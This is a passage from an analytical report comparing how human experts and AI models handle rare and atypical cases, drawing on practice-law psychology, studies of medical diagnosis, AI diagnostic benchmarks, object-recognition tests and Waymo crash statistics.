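How much fine-tuning or reasoning training helps depends largely on how often the model already gets a case right. Fine-tuning works well for facts the model recalls on some attempts, and reasoning training works well for problems it sometimes solves. Both can make these occasional successes regular, which may greatly reduce errors on moderately hard cases. Cases the model never gets right require something new, such as a worked solution, a document to consult or more examples in its initial training.

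Deceptive-surface cases can fall into this last group even when the model has all the knowledge it needs. If GPT-5.6-Sol used its shortcut for the exploding projectile in every attempt during training, GRPO would not train it to stop. Training on similar problems that it sometimes gets right might help, and so might a worked example that shows where the shortcut fails. Training also has to include unanswerable questions and reward the model for declining them.

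Reward-based training also needs a quick and reliable way to check answers. Maths and programming have one, but in medicine the correct diagnosis may emerge only months later, or never. Training on such cases depends on people who can identify the right answer, but they also have to learn unusual cases from limited feedback.

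## How human experts learn rare and atypical cases

A doctor may see an ordinary rash every week and an unusual form of it once a year. Psychologists have studied for about a century how people improve with practice, and their best-known result has the same mathematical form as the scaling laws for language models.

### The power law of practice

In a chapter of Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981), the psychologists Newell and Rosenbloom argue that the time people need for a task falls as a power law of practice:

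T = B × N^(−a)

Here T is the time the task takes, N is how many times the person has done it, B is the time on the first try and a sets how steeply the time falls. If the first try takes ten seconds and a is 0.3, the tenth takes about five seconds, the hundredth 2.5 and the thousandth 1.3. Each halving takes ten times as much practice as the one before. The law first appeared in a 1926 study of people tracing mazes seen in a mirror, and Newell and Rosenbloom want to extend it from physical skills to all kinds of learning.

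*Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) explains the power law of practice by the way people group things together. It uses a task with ten lights and ten buttons, in which a person presses the buttons that match the lit lights. There are 1,023 possible combinations. At first the person deals with each light separately, but with practice they learn to treat groups of lights as single patterns, or chunks. Large patterns recur less often than small ones. A given setting of two lights comes up in about a quarter of trials, while a given setting of all ten comes up about once in a thousand. Small patterns therefore produce most of the early gains, and later gains depend on larger patterns that seldom recur.

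In their simulation, a trial takes 13 steps plus 31 for each pattern used. Five lit lights take 168 steps when handled separately and 44 when they form one pattern. Over 72,633 simulated trials, the average time fell roughly as a power law, as it does for people. This resembles the quantization model of neural networks described earlier, in which learning separate pieces of knowledge in order of frequency also produces a smooth power law.

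Other psychologists think the true curve is exponential:

T = A + B × e^(−rN)

A is the time that practice cannot remove, B is now the removable time at the start, and r is the rate of learning. Under this law, every hundred trials remove the same share of the remaining removable time, whereas under the power law each hundred removes a smaller share than the last. *Refining the Law of Practice* compares the candidate laws across many kinds of experiment. A delayed exponential, in which learning starts slowly before the exponential decline begins, fits best in a clear majority.

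Averaging can make exponential learners look like they follow a power law. Suppose three people practise a task, and the time that practice can remove halves every 10 trials for the first person, every 100 for the second and every 1,000 for the third. After a few hundred trials the first has almost nothing left to gain, and soon only the third is still improving. The group's average time therefore falls more and more slowly, even though each person's rate of learning stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in repeated attempts at maths problems, where failure fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law on average.

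Both laws predict large early gains, so ordinary learning data often can't distinguish them. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, for example, radiology trainees' reading time per case fell by 174 seconds over 200 cases, and 101 seconds of that drop came in the first 50.

### What the two laws imply for rare cases

N is the number of times a person has done the task, not how long they have worked. If one kind of case makes up 1% of a doctor's patients, N for that kind grows a hundred times more slowly than the doctor's total number of patients. Whether this slower growth affects the relative rate of improvement depends on which law is right.

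Under the power law with a = 0.3, a kind of case that is a hundred times rarer takes about four times as long (100^0.3) at every stage of a career. Because this ratio stays fixed, the times for rare and common cases fall by the same factor with each tenfold increase in experience.

Under the exponential law, the ratio grows. Suppose the removable part of the error halves with every 100 cases of a given kind. After 1,000 patients, a doctor who has seen nearly 1,000 common cases and ten of the rare kind has eliminated over 99.8% of the removable error on the common cases and about 7% on the rare ones.

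These calculations assume that people learn nothing about rare cases from common ones and forget nothing between rare cases. They also describe how long people take rather than how many errors they make. Newell and Rosenbloom hold accuracy roughly constant, because people can work faster by making more errors, though they mention that similar curves seem to hold for other measures. We need studies that count errors on unusual cases to find out about those errors.

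### Typical and atypical patients

Doctors make more diagnostic errors when patients' symptoms are not typical of their disease. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 papers on the subject, nearly all of which linked atypical presentations to wrong or late diagnoses. One of these papers covered 434,877 people with heart attacks and found that hospitals were significantly less likely to make the right initial diagnosis when patients had no chest pain.

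Only 30 of the papers defined "atypical", and their definitions differed widely. Some relied on physicians' own judgement, which is a weakness because a doctor who has just missed a diagnosis may be quick to call the patient unusual. Harada and colleagues propose classifying the features of a case instead. A patient may lack the primary features that every textbook lists, and may show uncommon but known ones. The patient may also have what they call chameleon features, which are primary features of another disease. Patients with chameleon features are what this report calls deceptive-surface cases.

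These papers show that atypical patients are harder to diagnose, but not whether the difference shrinks as doctors gain skill. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988) tested this in *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*. They showed 100 slides of skin conditions to six first-year family medicine residents, six general practitioners and six dermatologists. The slides covered 20 common conditions, with two typical and three atypical slides of each, as judged by an academic dermatologist.

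Residents got 44% wrong, general practitioners 33% and dermatologists 14.5%. The dermatologists' error rate was about a third of the residents' on both typical and atypical slides. After adjusting for the smaller number of typical slides, they accounted for 40% of residents' errors, 42% of general practitioners' and 40% of dermatologists'.

The result held when general practitioners judged which slides were typical, although a majority of them agreed with the dermatologist on only 16 of the 44 slides that the dermatologist had called atypical.

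Norman and colleagues also sorted the slides by how many of the six residents had missed them, and again found that the experts' errors were no more concentrated on the hard slides than the residents' were. This is weaker evidence because luck affects any sorting by past errors, including in tests made from old models' failures. Any other group would look somewhat better than the residents on the "hard" slides and somewhat worse on the "easy" ones, which could hide a real shift of errors towards the hard slides. The comparison by typicality does not have this problem.

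The study is small and compares different people rather than following anyone through a career. It covers only common conditions, so it is about atypical cases, not rare ones. Still, it is a fairly clear example of errors on harder cases shrinking as fast as errors on easier ones.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the remaining errors. Dermatologists spent an average of 7.7 seconds on slides they got right and 17.5 seconds on slides they got wrong. The gap was smaller for residents, who averaged 9.0 and 12.2 seconds. Hesitation was therefore a better warning sign of error in dermatologists than in residents, but dermatologists rarely acted on it, answering "don't know" only 0.3% of the time.

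### What experts use besides the symptoms

Norman and colleagues suggest that memories of earlier patients matter more than better knowledge of symptoms. In a second experiment, general practitioners diagnosed a set of slides, some of which they had seen once, at least four weeks earlier, when they rated how typical each slide was. They misdiagnosed 31% of the typical slides they had seen before and 46% of those they hadn't. For atypical slides, the error rates were 48% and 60%. One earlier look helped with both kinds, though somewhat less with atypical ones. The doctors saw the same slides both times, so the experiment doesn't show how much seeing one atypical patient helps with diagnosing the next.

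Experienced doctors also make more use of a patient's background. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1996), in *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component*, describe earlier work in which facts such as age, medical history and risk factors were added to a complaint. The added facts raised the accuracy of recent graduates by about 37% and that of experienced family doctors by about 75%. The patients in that work had backgrounds typical of their disease. When a patient's background is unusual for the disease, relying on it may lead an expert towards the wrong diagnosis.

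Custers and colleagues cite a study in which doctors nearly always recognised the right diagnosis if it was among their first ideas, but missed it in about six of seven cases if it was not. In their own experiment, experienced physicians were especially sensitive to whether background and symptoms were both typical. The experiment measured reading times and probability estimates, but not whether the final diagnosis was right. The skin study could not test how this combination affects accuracy either, because its short histories were written to be typical of the condition even when the picture was not.

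### Broken ankles and the mix of practice cases

The results for X-rays are less encouraging than those for skin slides. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016) tested 130 people, from medical students to staff physicians, on up to 234 X-rays of children's ankles. They classified each X-ray as normal or abnormal and, if abnormal, marked the location of the abnormality. Abnormal X-rays were harder on average. The table compares these results with those from the skin slides. The error rates for typical and atypical slides are calculated from the overall rates and the shares given above.

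| | Typical skin slides | Atypical skin slides | Normal ankles | Abnormal ankles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, least → most expert group | 34% → 11% | 51% → 17% | 35% → 13% | 55% → 32% |
| Fall in percentage points | 23 | 34 | 22 | 23 |
| Errors fall by a factor of | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Odds of error fall by a factor of | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Boutis and colleagues report that expertise had a slightly greater effect on abnormal cases than on normal ones. That is true in percentage points, but the effect on abnormal cases was clearly smaller when measured as a ratio or in odds. The most expert group had only eight people, and abnormal X-rays were scored more strictly, because readers who noticed an abnormality but marked the wrong place got no credit.

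Some normal X-rays were among the hardest to read. In a growing child, extra centres of bone formation appear beside the main bones and can look like fragments of broken bone. On normal ankle X-rays, these centres raised the odds of an error by a factor of about 2.3. Such cases are deceptive in the same way as the exploding projectile, and readers have to see many X-rays of healthy children to learn to recognise them.

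Learning to find the fractures is slow. Eighteen residents in paediatrics worked through the same 234 X-rays with feedback after each one. They had correctly identified 50% of the abnormal cases they had seen after about 20 cases, 54% after 50 and 60% by the end. These percentages include early mistakes, so the residents' skill at the end was higher than 60%, but they were still missing many fractures. Trainees also remain weaker on particular kinds of case after practice. Boutis, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave radiology trainees similar online practice with children's X-rays. The odds of a right answer were twice as high when deliberate injury was not suspected, and 48 of the 171 cases with the most dangerous misses involved elbows.

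Since rare cases turn up slowly in ordinary work, teachers often fill practice sets with abnormal ones. Boutis and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Pusic and colleagues (2012) in which learners who practised on a higher proportion of normal X-rays missed more fractures. The best mix was between 50% and 70% abnormal. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, van Geel, Kok and colleagues trained 103 medical students on sets with either 30% or 70% normal X-rays. Students who had seen mostly abnormal X-rays found more of the abnormalities in the final test but also raised more false alarms. So the mix affects how readily learners report an abnormality, as well as how much practice they get with abnormal cases.

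Huang and colleagues found that extra examples of a rare task helped small language models. Extra examples help human readers too, but a student who has practised mainly on fractures may start to see them in healthy ankles.

### Missing what one seldom sees

People can also miss a rare thing that they know well. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

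Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues indicate that people can still tell a target from a non-target when targets are rare, but demand more evidence before saying yes. This stricter standard can reduce total errors even though people miss more targets. If 100 of 10,000 bags contain weapons, missing 30% of the weapons instead of 7% adds 23 errors. If the stricter standard also prevents false alarms on 1% of the other 9,900 bags, it prevents 99 errors. Total errors then fall by 76, while missed weapons rise from 7 to 30. An airport that judged its screeners by their overall error rate would reward the stricter standard.

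Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted test cases into the normal workload of radiologists who screen for breast cancer, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these cases. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. Newly trained airport screeners showed the same pattern in another study from Wolfe's group.

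A test full of rare cases can overstate how well people will handle them at work. Hardy, Flintham and Snaith (2016), in *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, found that radiographers spotted 87.1% of abnormalities in the usual artificial test sets but 78.5% in sets that matched a real workload. The share they missed was about 1.7 times as high in the realistic sets. The size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 16.8 percentage points.

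Training can reduce the problem. In the later experiments, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable standard when targets became rare again. Urging them to be careful worked less well.

### Years in practice

Doctors with more years in practice do not generally perform better, which gives some reason to doubt that experience alone teaches them to handle unusual patients. In *Systematic Review*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) examined 62 evaluations of how medical knowledge and quality of care vary with years in practice. In 32 of them, doctors with more years did worse on every outcome measured. More experienced doctors did better on some or all outcomes in only two, and in another two, performance rose with experience at first and later fell. The review is weak evidence about atypical patients in particular, because many of the outcomes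 concerned knowledge of current medicine or adherence to guidelines, on which recent graduates have an obvious advantage. It also mostly compares doctors from different generations, who trained in different ways.

A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and overall quality but did find that more experienced doctors gave safer care, particularly in surgery. This may be partly because surgeons usually learn within hours or days that an operation has gone wrong.

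Ericsson (2006) distinguishes the effects of experience from those of deliberate practice, which means working on particular weaknesses with feedback. The distinction affects what should count toward N, the amount of practice in the practice laws. A doctor who treats a rare disease as something else and never hears what happened to the patient has seen the case but probably hasn't learned from it.

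### Familiar moves and familiar emergencies

Knowledge can also make experts miss better solutions. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave chess players positions with two winning solutions, a well-known sequence ending in checkmate and a less familiar but quicker one. Many strong players found the familiar solution and missed the quicker one, though players of the same strength could find it when the familiar one was not available. The presence of the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

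In a companion study, the researchers tracked players' eyes. The players believed they were looking for a better solution and said so, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

The stronger the experts were, the less the familiar solution hindered them. This resembles the second half of the U-shaped curves for language models, where the largest models began to give the tempting answer less often. Testing for the first half would require beginners, who can't be misled by a sequence they have never learned but would probably miss the quicker win too.

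Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies that pilots have to practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the emergencies were presented as they are in training, but their responses were less appropriate and differed greatly from pilot to pilot when the emergencies came unexpectedly, as they would on a real flight. The researchers concluded that pilots had practised carrying out the response but not recognising when it was needed.

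Repeating the standard drill may do little about this. The pilots had practised all three emergencies many times, so N in the practice laws was high, and they were quick and accurate. But they had practised with a cue, since everyone in a training session knows roughly what is coming. The small networks in the training experiments also had a cue, in the form of a marker identifying the task.

Hatano and Inagaki (1986), in *Two Courses of Expertise*, distinguish between routine and adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work and can change them, or invent new ones, when the situation changes. Speed and accuracy on ordinary cases don't distinguish the two. Hatano and Inagaki think adaptive expertise grows when people meet varied problems, are free to experiment and belong to a group that values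 understanding. Settings where every task is standard and every mistake has serious consequences tend to produce routine experts.

### When intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when an expert's quick judgement can be trusted. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Confidence is not a substitute, because people can feel sure of judgements that meet neither condition.

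The two conditions apply to kinds of case rather than to people, so a dermatologist may meet both for common rashes and neither for a disease she has seen twice. Rare cases mainly fail the condition about practice. Cases with misleading features can fail the condition about cues, at least for anyone who relies on the first impression, even though a further test might give the right answer. Feedback can also be missing for common cases. For example, a radiologist who overlooks a small tumour may find out years later or not at all.

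Experts may be aware of some of these limits. In *Can clinical decision support systems be an asset in medical education?*, medical students diagnosed a typical case with almost 100% accuracy and an atypical one far less accurately. They also trusted their diagnosis less in the atypical case. Their average trust roughly matched their accuracy in that case but was much too low in the typical one. The study used only one case of each kind, so the result may depend on the cases chosen.

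### Why human and model curves are hard to compare

The exponent for human practice is not directly comparable to the exponent for model size. A practice curve follows one person over a growing number of cases, while a scaling curve usually compares separate models, each trained from the start, with different numbers of parameters and often different amounts of data and computation. Practicing on ten times as many cases is closer to training one model for longer than to building a model ten times larger.

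Even that comparison is loose, because a medical student starts with twenty years of general learning, so practice on skin slides resembles fine-tuning more than initial training. Comparing groups of people also makes it hard to isolate the effect of experience. Dermatologists have seen more rashes than family doctors, but they also chose dermatology and were selected for it.

Rare cases also make up different shares of what people and models learn from. A doctor sees the cases that occur in the local population. A language model is trained on textbooks and case reports, and journals publish case reports largely because the patients are unusual. A disease that a family doctor sees once in a career may therefore appear in thousands of training documents, while an ordinary but odd-looking rash that nobody wrote up may hardly appear at all.

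Comparing errors on hard cases directly with errors on easy ones avoids the horizontal axis. In Norman and colleagues' study, residents got 34% of typical slides and 51% of atypical slides wrong, while dermatologists got 11% and 17% wrong. One could ask whether a model that gets 11% of the same typical slides wrong also gets about 17% of the atypical ones wrong, regardless of its parameter count. A higher figure would mean that the model is worse at unusual cases than a person who is equally good at ordinary ones. This comparison requires testing doctors and models on the same patients.

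## Doctors and models on the same typical and unusual patients

Researchers can test doctors and a model on the same cases to see whose error rate rises more from typical to unusual ones. A Microsoft AI study published in *Science* in October 2026 comes close to this design. Doctors and an AI system worked on two sets of cases, one much more unusual than the other.

### How Microsoft tested its system

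The system, called MAI-DxO, is a procedure for running a language model, and it works with models from several companies. The model plays five doctors on a panel. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful tests, and one checks for mistakes. The panel then agrees to ask a question, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis.

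*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, used 304 test cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects cases for being difficult and instructive. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumour, so the set mixes rare diseases with common ones that were hard to recognise.

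Each case starts with a summary of two or three sentences. The doctor or AI making the diagnosis then requests more information from a separate language model, which has the full case file and reveals only what is requested. If the file doesn't contain a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test doesn't lead to the diagnosis. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies and found problems with eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

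The 21 physicians in the early version worked in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the original articles are online. They got 19.9% of the cases right, and the best physician got 41%.

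### Who loses more on the hard cases?

The *Science* version added a condition in which physicians could use references, and a second set of cases from emergency department records. MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On the more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80% right and physicians 47%. The table shows these results as error rates.

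| | Emergency cases (more typical) | Journal cases (very hard) | Errors rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 20% | 17% | 0.85 |
| Physicians (with references on the journal cases) | 53% | 64% | 1.2 |
| Physicians' errors as a multiple of MAI-DxO's | 2.7 | 3.8 | |

At face value, unusual patients raise doctors' error rate more than the AI system's. Physicians erred about a fifth more often on the journal cases than on the emergency cases, while MAI-DxO erred slightly less often. The odds of an error show the same pattern, rising by a factor of 1.6 for the physicians and falling a little for MAI-DxO. If the physicians had no references for the emergency cases, the fair comparison is with their 78% error rate on the journal cases, which makes their gap wider.

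But the two sets differ in their sources as well as in how unusual the patients are. The journal cases come from long, carefully edited articles. The emergency cases come from hospital records and are closer in form to discharge summaries, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on the test's official page, *SDBench*. These records may leave out a crucial finding or give a diagnosis that another doctor would dispute.

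Flaws like these could change the result. Suppose that nobody could reach the official diagnosis from the record in 10% of the emergency cases, and that the journal cases have no such problem. On the remaining emergency cases, MAI-DxO would err 11% of the time and physicians 48%. MAI-DxO's error rate would then be 1.5 times as high on the journal cases as on these emergency cases, and the physicians' rate would be 1.3 times as high. The model's error rate would therefore rise proportionally more on unusual patients, although the physicians' rate would still rise by more percentage points. Nobody has shown that a tenth of the records are flawed, but audits of other tests have found higher rates of flaws.

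The study also included no specialists or teams, though a generalist who met one of the journal cases at work would probably refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases. The physicians' extra errors on them therefore partly reflect how doctors divide work by specialty. A hospital may have a smaller gap between typical and unusual patients than any single generalist.

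References raised the physicians' share of correct diagnoses on the journal cases from 22% to 36%, so some of the physicians' failures came from not remembering facts about diseases they seldom see. Language models have an advantage in recalling such facts because they learn from many published case reports.

### Better models or a better procedure?

Most of the system's skill on hard cases comes from the underlying model. In the early version, GPT-4o, used on its own with a simple prompt, got 49.3% of the journal cases right, and o3, a later OpenAI model with reasoning training, got 78.6%. Errors on these very hard cases thus fell 2.4-fold within about a year. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, likewise says that, according to data in the *Science* paper, much of the gain came from stronger underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best.

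We can't credit this improvement to scale alone, because o3 was also trained differently and gathered far more evidence. Its tests cost $7,850 per case, compared with $2,745 for GPT-4o. Nori and colleagues observed that weaker models generated fewer possible diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have identified the right one.

The panel procedure raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models, with the largest gains for weak ones. o3's accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 81.9%, but the cost of its tests fell by about 40%. One case shows how the procedure can help with a misleading first impression. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, it considered early on that the patient might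 have swallowed something in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

Models in general seem prone to settling on a diagnosis too early. In a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, as summarised by the market research company M3 Global Research, models tended to do this when several diagnoses were possible. Doctors make the same mistake, and it is especially harmful with atypical patients, whose first symptoms suggest the wrong disease.

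Running several panels in parallel, and using another to choose among their diagnoses, raised o3's accuracy further, from 81.9% to 85.5%. That removed only about a fifth of the errors. Either the panels mostly made the same mistakes, or the final panel often failed to pick the right diagnosis when one was available.

The 83% in *Science* is no higher than this, even though newer models were available by then. The two versions may not cover exactly the same cases. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes by the automatic judge. When doctors checked 112 of its verdicts in the early version, they disagreed with five, and in four of those the judge had rejected a correct diagnosis.

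### Why a published puzzle differs from a rare patient

A doctor reading one of these journal cases already knows that it is unusual. In a clinic, a patient with a rare disease arrives among hundreds of people with ordinary ones, and much of the difficulty is noticing that this patient is different.

The same findings can call for different diagnoses in a clinic and in a collection of puzzle cases. Suppose one in a thousand clinic patients with a certain complaint has a rare disease, and a particular blood result appears in all patients with the disease and in 2% of the others. Among a thousand of these patients, about 21 will have the blood result, and only one of them will have the disease. A doctor who diagnoses the disease from this result alone will be right about 5% of the time. In a collection of puzzle cases where half of the patients with this complaint have the disease, the same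 diagnosis will be right about 98% of the time.

A system can therefore score well on puzzles by suspecting rare diseases too readily. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their journal patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms. They also could not say whether the gains on hard cases would carry over to everyday cases. The emergency cases provide some evidence on this, but people who come to an emergency department do not represent everyone who sees a doctor.

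Knowing that the cases are unusual presumably helps people as well as models. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed a far smaller share of cancers in a session full of them than in their ordinary work. So the physicians' 36% may also be higher than they would manage with such patients in practice, at least without a specialist to ask.

The way a case is written can also make it easier to diagnose. Dr Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters, in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), that multiple-choice tests are unrealistic because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft's test is much closer to practice, but each case still begins with a short summary. One describes a man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs, and adds that red cells made up 56.9% of his blood, well above normal. The summary doesn't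 reveal the diagnosis, but its writers knew how the case had turned out when they chose which facts to mention. A real patient may describe the symptoms badly or forget to mention the important one.

Journals also favour cases that somebody solved. A patient whose disease no one identified makes a poor teaching case, so the rare patients who most need help may be missing from the test.

The models could have seen the published answers during training. The researchers therefore set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems did at least as well on these as on the older cases, so memorised answers don't explain the scores.

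Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with those of physicians who see the same patients. The test would include the natural mix of ordinary and unusual cases. Rare cases would still be hard to study, because 10,000 patients would include only about ten with a disease that affects one in a thousand.

### Emergency and rare-disease tests

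Other studies of emergency patients have produced very different scores. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model was o1 and the cases were real, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, expert physicians got 92% right and three ChatGPT models got between 97% and 99%, but the researchers saw no clear evidence that the models were better.

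Physicians' accuracy on emergency cases therefore ranged from 47%, in Microsoft's study, to 92%. That 45-point spread is far larger than the 11-point gap between typical and very hard cases within Microsoft's study. It probably comes from differences in the patients, how much information the physicians received and how strictly the researchers scored the answers. This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a difference between two sets of cases that researchers built separately.

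Averages also can't show how often doctors and models misjudge emergencies that look harmless, such as a heart attack without chest pain. To find out, researchers would have to sort patients by how typical their symptoms were and report doctors' and models' errors for each group.

Tests made up entirely of rare diseases have the opposite limitation. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors and a language model diagnosed the same 40 rare-disease cases. Such a test can show whether the doctors or the model are better at diagnosing rare diseases. But without common diseases for comparison, a lead could reflect better knowledge of orthopaedics in general.

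The doctors then saw the model's main suggestion and five alternatives, with a warning that these might be wrong, and diagnosed the same cases again on the same day. This is closer to how hospitals might use a model, but people sometimes correct themselves on a second look, so an improvement between the rounds would not be entirely due to the model.

### Objects in unusual poses

The ideal medical experiment would show doctors and models the same disease both with and without its usual symptoms. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent with pictures in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They made computer images of 51 everyday objects, each upright and in rotated poses, with no background. People and models chose between two names for the object, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Because the object was the same in both conditions,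 any difference in accuracy had to come from the rotation.

The people had either unlimited time or a glimpse of 40 or 150 milliseconds. After each glimpse, a flickering pattern interrupted further visual processing. The table gives error rates.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 9.8% | 30.2% |
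| Five image-recognition networks, average | 0.4% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 2.3% |

With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. Their few errors, about four in each condition, were probably mostly slips such as pressing the wrong key. The five image-recognition networks did slightly better than people on upright objects but far worse on rotated ones, so the gap between upright and rotated objects is clearly wider for the networks here.

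An overall score could hide this difference. If 5% of the objects in a collection were rotated, the networks and the people would both get about 2% of the pictures wrong, but rotated objects would account for about 80% of the networks' errors and about 3% of the people's.

The choice of pictures somewhat exaggerates the networks' weakness. The researchers picked 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, although it fails on only 14.5% of random rotations. The five networks were right on 80.0% of the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% of those it had not. Weighting these figures to match random rotations raises their accuracy from 67% to about 76%. People got nearly all of the rotated pictures right whether or not EfficientNet had failed on them.

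People did much better with more time. After a 40-millisecond glimpse, they did about as badly on rotated objects as the networks. Going from 40 to 150 milliseconds cut their errors 2.6-fold on rotated objects and 4.9-fold on upright ones, so at first errors fell faster on the easy pictures. With unlimited time, errors on rotated objects fell another tenfold while errors on upright objects stayed at 2%, and the gap disappeared. In that last step, people had also seen the pictures before and could read the two names while looking, though Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have had a negligible effect.

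When people could look for as long as they liked, they took only about two seconds on average. They may use the time to gather more visual evidence, to pass signals back and forth between areas of the brain, or to move their eyes over the object. Eye movements can't explain the early gains, since people had already improved greatly by 150 milliseconds. The image-recognition networks can't use extra time because they put every picture through the same series of steps.

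People made different mistakes from the networks, even when they had little time to look. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because the stretcher's legs look like matches, while most people saw that the overall shape was wrong for a matchstick. People who had only a glimpse confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, while the networks could use the fine pattern on the jellyfish's surface to tell the two apart.

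The best image-recognition network still got 29.9% of the rotated objects wrong after training on 3.6 billion images. Among the models that also handle text, GPT-4o did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both Gemini models came close to people with unlimited time. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lighter of the two, scored within about one picture of Pro. By 2024, the gap between ordinary and unusual views had nearly closed in some models, and size alone doesn't explain why.

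## Driverless cars and rare events on the road

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the hard cases, so the results can't show how often an AI system meets such cases in everyday use. Driverless taxis meet hard cases as often as those cases occur in ordinary traffic. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the largest public record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data page.

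### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, or about 182 instead of 1,023. Waymo estimated the human figure from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Both figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

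Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a figure that includes no such correction. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the reduction would be smaller relative to sober, attentive drivers. Waymo's cars can also get help from remote workers in uncommon situations, so the record reflects both the software and those workers.

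The table shows how the reduction varies. The last two rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Crashes fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 36 |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 27 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 13 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 7 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 1.9 |
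| All injury crashes | 1,023 | 182 | 5.6 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 19 |

Rear-end crashes make up 17% of human drivers' crashes but 48% of Waymo's. As in the invented model at the start of this report, uneven progress changes the mix of remaining failures. But the remaining crashes may not be hard cases for the software, because a car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

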